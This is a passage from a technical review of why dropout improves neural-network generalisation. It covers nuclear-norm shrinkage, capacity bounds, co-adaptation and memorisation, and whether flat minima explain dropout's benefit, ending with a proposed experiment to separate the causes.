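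Take one hidden layer of m units, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1. The dropout penalty is λ = (1 − p)/p times the sum, over hidden units, of the squared length of the unit's input weights times that of its output weights. Many pairs of weight matrices give the same M. Among them, the smallest possible penalty is

(λ/m) × (nuclear norm of M)².

The network reaches this minimum when it is "equalised", meaning that all its hidden units contribute equally. The penalty then depends only on the total strength of the patterns, so the nuclear norm appears for the same reason as the sum of group lengths did above.

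A penalty on this total removes weak patterns completely. Suppose the patterns in the data have strengths 3, 1 and 0.1, and the network has ten hidden units and p = 0.5, so λ/m is 0.1. With unlimited data, minimising the loss plus the penalty reduces each strength by 0.33, or to zero if the strength is less than 0.33. The strengths become 2.67, 0.67 and 0, so the rank falls from three to two. This improves predictions if the weakest pattern is noise.

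For deeper linear networks, the penalty has more terms. One of them is the product of the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, summed over all paths. Mianjy and Arora prove that the smallest possible penalty for a given M is still at least a constant times the squared nuclear norm. The constant grows with depth and drop rate, and shrinks with width. The penalty equals this lower bound only for equalised networks, and Mianjy and Arora did not establish whether every M has an equalised form.

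In their experiments with artificial data, dropout shrank the singular values and set the smallest to zero, with a stronger effect at higher drop rates. However, it did not shrink the remaining values by equal amounts, as a nuclear-norm penalty would. They left open how the penalty affects generalisation and how it changes in networks with non-linear units.

In a linear network with one output, M has only one singular value, so the penalty only shrinks all the predictions by the same factor. Arora and colleagues argue that this is not useful. The effect of dropout therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as the drop rate.

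Dropout had a clear benefit in an experiment on predicting film ratings, a task where low rank is useful. The MovieLens dataset contains 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users. A common method predicts each rating from a short list of numbers for the user and another for the film, which amounts to a linear network whose hidden units are the "factors". The table shows the typical size of the error on test ratings, averaged over 50 runs.

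| Factors | No dropout, end of training | No dropout, best point in training | Dropout, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.799 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.776 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.777 |

The final test error rose with the number of factors when models were trained without dropout, but with dropout the larger models did better than the smallest. They also beat the models trained without dropout at their best point in training, even though Arora and colleagues used the test ratings to choose that point. Dropout raised the training error, so the simpler model here fits its training data less closely.

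### A capacity bound for ReLU networks

Arora and colleagues extend the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output. They define a unit's flow as the absolute value of its output weight times the root mean square of its activation. The dropout penalty is λ times the sum of the squared flows. If α is the sum of the flows and m is the number of hidden units, then α² is at most m times the sum of the squared flows, so a small penalty keeps α small.

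They then bound the Rademacher complexity of all networks with a given α. This is a measure of how well the best network in a set can match random labels of +1 and −1. If it is low, the networks can't fit arbitrary labels, and their training and test losses must be similar. The bound is

2α × √(D/(βn)),

where n is the number of training examples and D is the number of dimensions that the inputs span. The number β is at most ½ and depends on the data. It is the smallest share of a unit's mean squared input that passes through the ReLU, whatever the unit's weights. Most earlier bounds for dropout needed a separate limit on the size of the weights, while this one needs only the dropout penalty and the condition on the data.

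The resulting guarantee for the test loss is too loose to be useful in practice. It adds about 16α√(D/(βn)) to the training loss, and α is at least 1 for a network whose outputs match labels of +1 and −1. With 60,000 examples that span 784 dimensions, and β = ½, the added term is at least 2.6, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of only 1.

The bound could still be useful for ranking networks. Arora and colleagues trained networks of different widths to tell the handwritten digits 4 and 7 apart, with keep probabilities of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. All of them reached 100% training accuracy. At every width, more dropout gave a smaller gap between training and test loss, and a smaller value of α/√n went with a smaller gap. This supports the capacity account for networks with zero training error, where it is most needed. But a smaller gap does not always mean a lower test loss,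 because dropout can narrow the gap by raising the training loss.

### Less co-adaptation

The original argument for dropout was that it prevents co-adaptation. Arora and colleagues measure this by how equal the flows through the units are. Their measure is 1 if all units have the same flow, and 0.1 if one unit in a network of 100 carries all of it. The measure was closer to 1 with more dropout, which contradicts Helmbold and Long's earlier claim that dropout does not prevent co-adaptation. The flows also became fairly equal without dropout, so ordinary training has some of the same bias.

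Units with equal flows can still make similar mistakes. Mori and Mignacco (2025) studied this second aspect of co-adaptation in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*. They trained a "student" network on examples labelled by a fixed "teacher" network, with random noise added to the labels. In their main example, the student has two hidden units and the teacher has one. Each student unit's weights have a part that points along the teacher's weights and a part that comes from noise. The two units' errors add up if their noisy parts are similar, and partly cancel if those parts are unrelated.

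With a keep probability of 0.68, the noisy parts were much less correlated than without dropout, because the units often trained on different examples. Each unit was also less aligned with the teacher, because it received fewer updates. The benefit of less correlated noise outweighed the loss of alignment, so the test error fell.

The best keep probability depends on the label noise. For this two-unit student at a learning rate of 1, the formula for early training gives 0.91 without label noise and 0.34 when the noise has a variance of 1. However, if the learning rate is also set to its best value, the best keep probability early in training is 1 (no dropout), so lower learning rates could replace dropout at that stage. Later in training, when the teacher has several units, each student unit normally specialises by learning mainly from one teacher unit, but this never happens if the keep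 probability is below a critical value.

This account seems to contradict condensation, in which units become more alike rather than more independent. Both can happen if the units share the useful part of their weights and differ in the noisy part. But fully condensed units would have identical directions and make the same errors, so averaging over them would not cancel those errors. The settings also differ, because Mori and Mignacco used a new example at every step. Their student had no fixed training set to memorise, so the result applies only indirectly to networks with zero training loss.

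### Less memorisation of noise

Dropout might also make it harder to memorise examples that do not follow any pattern. If a network stores the label of such an example in a single unit, it gets the example wrong whenever dropout turns that unit off.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) compared training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with training on versions of those datasets with random labels or images. Networks tended to learn simple patterns before they memorised noise. With a suitable drop rate, dropout made the random data harder to fit without reducing test performance on the real data, so it did not simply weaken the network's ability to learn.

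Dropout hinders memorisation but does not prevent it. In *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), networks still memorised labels when 80% of them were noisy, even with dropout or weight decay. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), networks with standard dropout could still overfit the training set, including its mislabelled images. If networks with and without dropout both reach zero training error on data with some wrong labels, both have memorised those labels, so any advantage of dropout must come from how the networks memorised them.

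### Weight expansion

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Expansion*, propose that dropout helps by making the weights less correlated. They treat the weights of a trained network as random quantities scattered around the solution, and define a layer's weight volume as the determinant of its weights' correlation matrix. For two weights with correlation ρ, the volume is 1 − ρ², which is 1 when they are uncorrelated, 0.75 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.19 when ρ is 0.9.

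A PAC-Bayes bound links weight volume to generalisation by limiting the expected test loss of a network drawn at random from around the solution. The bound is tighter if the weights have moved less from their starting values and if the weight volume is larger. To link dropout to weight volume, Jin and colleagues prove that, in a single training step, dropout with keep probability p multiplies the correlation between the updates of two different units' weights by at most p, so a keep probability of 0.5 at least halves it. The proof assumes that dropout only multiplies the usual updates by independent random factors, and it does not cover a whole training run.

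Jin and colleagues measured a weight volume of 0.32 with dropout and 0.16 without it in a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They also found that other kinds of noise that increase the volume generally improved generalisation, while noise that reduces it made generalisation worse. The results with other noise are better evidence that weight volume affects generalisation than a comparison of networks with and without dropout.

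But weight volume is related to flatness. Jin and colleagues estimate it either by perturbing the trained weights and keeping the versions whose loss is almost unchanged, or by using the Hessian. Both methods depend on the shape of the loss around the solution, and Jin and colleagues associate a larger volume with a flatter minimum. An increase in volume could therefore be another sign of the flatness that dropout produces.

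## Is flatness the reason for the better test accuracy?

Flatness is probably not the main reason, although studies so far have not tested this directly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) is the largest study to vary dropout. In its networks, more dropout almost always narrowed the gap between training and test error, but most measures of flatness did not predict this narrowing. They predicted the effect of the learning rate much better. In other comparisons, sharper minima generalise better than flat ones.

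### Three separate claims

The flatness explanation combines three claims, which need different evidence:

- Dropout leads to flatter minima. Testing this takes networks trained with and without dropout and compared at the same training loss.
- Flat minima generalise better. Testing this takes many minima reached in different ways, because a pattern that appears when one setting changes may not hold for another.
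- Dropout improves test accuracy because it leads to flatter minima. Testing this takes an experiment that changes flatness while dropout stays the same.

The last claim does not follow from the other two. Condensation, for example, could both improve a network's predictions and flatten its loss. Flatness would then accompany the better accuracy without causing it.

### Why flat minima might generalise better

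The oldest argument is about description length. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the training loss stays low over an interval of width 0.01, specifying that interval takes about log₂(2/0.01) = 7.6 bits. An interval ten times wider takes only 4.3 bits. A short description matters because it limits how much the network can memorise. Random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes contain about 200,000 bits of information, so a network that can be described in fewer bits could not have stored them all. But a million weights at 4.3 bits each still take 4.3 million bits, so this simple count guarantees nothing for a large network.

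Fan and colleagues describe a second argument, about margins. Changing a classifier's weights shifts the boundaries between its classes. If the training examples are still classified correctly after such shifts, the boundaries are probably not very close to them, so similar new examples should also be classified correctly.

PAC-Bayes bounds turn the idea into a guarantee. They apply to a network whose weights receive random noise after training. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

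average test error ≤ average training error + √((KL + log(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))),

where both averages are over the noise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a distribution chosen before seeing the data. If both distributions are normal with standard deviation σ, one centred on the trained weights w and the other on the starting weights w₀, then KL = |w − w₀|²/(2σ²).

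At a flat minimum, σ can be larger before the training error rises, and a larger σ makes KL smaller. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and weights that have moved a distance of 10, the square root is 0.22 at σ = 0.1, so the test error is at most 22 percentage points above the training error. At σ = 0.2, the limit is 11 points. At σ = 0.02, the limit is over 100 points, so it is useless.

The bound guarantees a small generalisation gap if the minimum is flat enough and the weights have not moved too far, but a sharp minimum can also have a small gap.

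### The rescaling objection

In the one-unit network f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) from the first section, Dinh and colleagues' rescaling can raise the Hessian trace fiftyfold without affecting test accuracy.

Rescaling can make any such minimum sharper, but it can make one flatter only up to a limit. When w₁w₂ = 1, the trace w₁² + w₂² is at least 2. If two units instead contribute 1.5 and −0.5 to the same total, the trace is at least 4. Rescaling therefore can't always make a wasteful solution as flat as the flattest one.

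*Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) builds on this limit by studying multi-index models, in which the right answer depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. The inputs are normally distributed, and the network has one hidden layer with at least n units for n training examples. Some perfect fits predict badly because their hidden units do not point along the relevant directions. For ReLU units, the trace of these fits is at least about √n times the smallest possible trace, however one rescales their weights. With 10,000 examples, the factor is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

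They also prove a positive result for targets that are sums of functions, each depending on a single direction in the input. If there is little label noise and the network can represent the target well, every perfect fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a low test loss. The result depends on the data. Vardhan and colleagues discuss an earlier counterexample by Wen and colleagues, in which the inputs contain only +1 and −1 and some of the flattest fits generalise badly. The theorem also does not show whether training reaches the flattest fits, and dropout may not reach them, since lowering R1 can raise the trace.

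### Measures that ignore rescaling

Another reply to Dinh and colleagues is to use a measure that rescaling can't change, such as relative flatness with the right normalisation, or adaptive sharpness. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) examine adaptive sharpness in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. It is the rise in loss when each weight is changed in proportion to its size. For small random changes, the average rise is proportional to the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. In the one-unit network, this sum is w₁²w₂² + w₂²w₁² = 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

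For squared loss and one output, the part of this measure that comes from the output weights is the average of Σⱼcᵢⱼ² over the training examples, which is R1 up to a constant factor. So dropout on the last hidden layer does penalise a form of sharpness that rescaling can't change.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, takes a more general approach and treats all rescaled versions of a network as a single point. In the one-unit network, the only remaining coordinate is the product c = w₁w₂. The loss is ½(c − 1)², so its curvature is 1 for every choice of w₁ and w₂ with that product. For perfect fits under squared loss, Miyagawa proves that

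average squared slope of the prediction with respect to the input ≤ constant × quotient flatness,

where quotient flatness is the Hessian trace on this reduced space. A small trace therefore limits how much the predictions change when the inputs change slightly. This leads to a generalisation bound if the training inputs cover the data distribution closely enough.

Miyagawa also proves a bound for minibatch training that is stable near a perfect fit, meaning that one step does not enlarge small deviations on average. The quotient flatness is then at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. For B = 32 and η = 0.1, the limit is 640. In a test on a ReLU network with ten hidden units, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and learning rate satisfied the bound. The theory covers minibatch noise but not dropout.

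Removing rescaling does not give a unique measure of flatness, because the trace also depends on how we measure distance in the reduced space. If the right answer in the one-unit example is 2 instead of 1, the curvature at the perfect fit is 1 with respect to c but 4 with respect to log c.

The choice between average and worst-case sharpness also matters, because the two can rank solutions in opposite orders. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a simple linear model in which, after suitable scaling, average sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values. The coefficients (2, 0) have a smaller sum than (1.2, 1.2) but a larger maximum. The sum suits data in which few features matter, and the maximum data in which many do.

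With cross-entropy loss, these measures still depend on how confident the network is. For two classes, if the output weights point in the same direction as the hidden activations, relative flatness is m²q(1 − q), where m is the margin and q is the probability of the wrong class. If the margin is 5, doubling the output weights raises it to 10 and lowers the measure from 0.17 to 0.0045. The minimum then looks about 37 times flatter, although no classification has changed. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing the network's scores by their spread before measuring sharpness.

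### Making networks sharper on purpose

The most direct evidence that flatness matters comes from Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. They first studied grokking by training a small transformer on modular arithmetic for a million steps. Relative flatness, a measure that is larger for sharper minima, stayed high while the network memorised its training data, then fell sharply at about the time the network began to generalise. The strong weight decay they used could have caused both changes, so the timing does not show that flatness caused the generalisation.

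They therefore changed flatness directly by subtracting a multiple of relative flatness from the training loss, which rewards sharp minima. In some runs they removed this reward partway through training, and in others they kept it until the end.

| | CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | ImageNet-100 (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Best validation accuracy | About 78% | About 43% |
| Validation accuracy with the reward throughout | About 60% | About 38% |
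| Relative flatness just before removing the reward | 2,210 | 22,213 |
| Relative flatness at the end of that run | 1.9 | 313 |

Accuracy rose soon after Han and colleagues removed the reward. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the reward changes more than flatness. With cross-entropy, a network can increase relative flatness by making less confident predictions or by having larger weights, and either could reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues note that the reward conflicts with the cross-entropy loss and works only while the network is uncertain. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the reward, and this regularisation contributed to the recovery.

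Even if extreme sharpness reduces accuracy, that does not show that dropout helps by increasing flatness. Ordinary training already leads to fairly flat minima, so dropout would have to help by making them flatter still. Han and colleagues report that encouraging flatter minima than usual does not substantially improve generalisation, so the extra flatness that this explanation relies on has only a weak effect.

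### Flat minima that fail and sharp minima that work

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that a perfectly flat minimum can still generalise badly. They use convex problems, which have no separate valleys, and count a minimum as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero everywhere within some distance of it.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose each of many features is randomly on or off in each example, and the loss on an example is the sum of max(wᵢ, 0)² over the features that are on. With only a few training examples, some feature is likely to be off in all of them, and the training loss then does not depend on its weight.

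| Weights | Training loss | Training loss after a small change | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the unseen feature, −1 for the others | 0 | Always 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 for every feature | 0 | Can rise | 0 |
| −1 for every feature | 0 | Always 0 | 0 |

Measuring flatness on the training data can't detect a mistake about a feature that never appears in that data. Schliserman and colleagues also prove that an algorithm designed to find flat minima can end in one that generalises poorly, in a setting where ordinary gradient descent generalises well. They built these problems to be difficult, so the results disprove the general rule that flat minima generalise well, but don't show how often it fails in practice.

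In experiments on real images, the relationship between flatness and test accuracy depended on what the researchers changed. Fan and colleagues used 500 random directions to measure the volume of the region around each solution where the training loss stayed below 0.1. When they added wrongly labelled images to the training data, the solutions had smaller volumes and generalised worse, as the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts. When they varied the batch size, solutions with larger volumes had higher test accuracy. But when they added correctly labelled images, the new solutions were sharper on the original small dataset and generalised much better.

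*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* finds a similar split among networks trained on CIFAR-10. Without regularisation, networks at flatter minima had smaller gaps between training and test results. But weight decay and training on altered images can improve generalisation while making minima sharper. The same was often true of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), although its inventors designed it to find flat minima. These differences in sharpness appeared in measures such as relative flatness, so rescaling whole layers can't explain them. However, training on altered images may have left the networks less confident on the originals, which can make a minimum look sharper.

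These two comparisons show that a method can improve generalisation and produce sharper minima, even if flatness predicts generalisation among networks trained without that method. Neither comparison varied dropout.

### When only dropout changes

Jiang and colleagues did vary dropout, using keep probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. They also varied batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser, with three options for each, and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination of the seven settings, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. To compare networks at similar training losses, they stopped each run at a cross-entropy of about 0.01, which over 95% of the networks reached.

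The measure of sharpness was the largest change to the weights that kept training error at 10% or less, so a smaller value meant a sharper minimum. The changes were either random or worst-case, and either equal in size for all weights or proportional to each weight.

They then took groups of three networks that differed in only one setting and compared every pair. A pair counts as +1 if the sharper network had the larger gap between training and test error, and −1 if it had the smaller one. The average over all pairs is 1 if sharpness always predicts which network has the larger gap, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

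| Change to the weights | Only learning rate varies, CIFAR-10 | Only dropout varies, CIFAR-10 | Only dropout varies, SVHN | Only dropout varies, CIFAR-10, stopped at a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal size | 0.74 | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case, equal size | 0.71 | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Worst-case, in proportion to each weight | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

(SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.)

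When only the learning rate varied, all three measures identified the network with the smaller gap in more than 85% of pairs. When only dropout varied, the best of them was right in 57% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 66% on SVHN. A fourth measure, based on random changes proportional to each weight, scored −0.22 for dropout on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment five times and got almost the same results, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain them.

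On CIFAR-10, predicting that the network with more dropout has the smaller gap scored 0.97, which means the prediction was right in about 98% of pairs. Because dropout's effect was so consistent, the negative scores in the table mean that networks with more dropout were usually sharper by those measures. For worst-case changes of equal size, they were sharper in about two thirds of pairs.

This conflicts with the experiments by Zhang and Xu and by Kaur and colleagues, in which dropout led to flatter minima. The choice of measure may explain the difference, since Jiang and colleagues looked at fairly large changes that raise the training error, while the Hessian describes very small changes to the loss. The remaining training loss may also explain it, because the runs did not all stop at exactly 0.01. Networks with more dropout usually finished with a slightly higher loss, which can make them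 look sharper. The scores also rose for all three measures when training stopped at a loss of 0.1, so the result depends partly on the stopping point.

The same study also suggests that dropout works at least partly other than through flatness. For a pair of networks chosen from the whole collection, the worst-case measure with proportional changes removes 17% of the uncertainty about which one has the larger gap. If the drop rates of both networks are known, the measure removes 26% of the uncertainty that remains. Sharpness thus predicts the gap better after accounting for dropout, as we would expect if dropout narrows the gap without a matching change in sharpness.

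Jiang and colleagues still concluded that sharpness measures were the most promising of the more than 40 they tested. The worst-case measure with proportional changes averaged 0.52 over all seven settings, but its result for dropout was weak.

### Later comparisons

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises this use of averages. It tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues under many training conditions. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction. Some measures were much more reliable on SVHN alone, where they worked in about 90% of the conditions.

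Andriushchenko and colleagues compared larger networks, including 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different settings. The transformers' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Some used both dropout and stochastic depth, which switches off whole blocks, and the others used neither. Adaptive sharpness, corrected for confidence, clearly separated these two groups, but the groups did not differ in test error in the same way. Sharpness was therefore related to the training method a network used rather than to how well it generalised. Without the correction for confidence, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

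Because dropout and stochastic depth always changed together, this comparison can't isolate dropout. The networks also may not have reached zero training error. To check whether that mattered, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets whose training images were altered in the same way, flatter networks did better. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they corrected for confidence. These networks differed in learning rate, use of SAM and alterations to the training images, but not in dropout.

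Kaur and colleagues' experiment tests dropout alone more cleanly. High drop rates reduced accuracy even though the minima kept getting flatter, so flatter minima were not always more accurate. This does not rule out a benefit from flatness at low drop rates, because heavy dropout could do some other harm that outweighs the benefit.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A direct test would change flatness while keeping dropout and the training loss fixed. One could train four groups of networks and stop them all at the same dropout-off loss:

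| Training | Sharpness | Test accuracy if flatness is the reason | Test accuracy if flatness only accompanies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | High | Low | Low |
| Dropout | Low | High | High |
| Dropout plus a reward for sharpness | Raised to the level without dropout | Low | High |
| No dropout plus a penalty on sharpness | Lowered to the level with dropout | High | Low |

(The table assumes that dropout does lower sharpness in these networks. If it does not, flatness can't be the reason.)

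None of the studies above ran this experiment. Han and colleagues came closest, since they rewarded sharpness directly, but they did not compare networks with and without dropout. They used the same design to test another possible cause of good generalisation, neural collapse, in which the activations for each class cluster tightly around their average. Accuracy did not fall when they prevented this clustering, so they concluded that it was unnecessary for good generalisation. The row with dropout and a reward for sharpness would test flatness in the same way.

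Testing the plain Hessian trace requires no training. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network trained with dropout can raise its trace to that of a network trained without dropout and leave its accuracy unchanged, so a low trace in the final network can't itself be the reason for good accuracy. The experiment is informative only if it uses a flatness measure that rescaling can't change.

However, Jiang and colleagues warn that adding a measure to the loss as a reward or penalty can make training harder, or merely repeat what ordinary training already does. Comparing existing networks would avoid this. One could pick pairs from a collection like their 2,187 networks, with different drop rates but equal sharpness and equal training loss. If the network with more dropout still had the smaller gap, the measured sharpness could not explain the difference.

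The simplest networks are the least suitable for this test. With one hidden layer, squared loss and one output, the normalised form of relative flatness equals R1 multiplied by a constant. Cancelling the change in flatness would then also cancel dropout's penalty, so the experiment could not separate their effects. The experiment would need deeper networks, or a measure of flatness that R1 does not determine.
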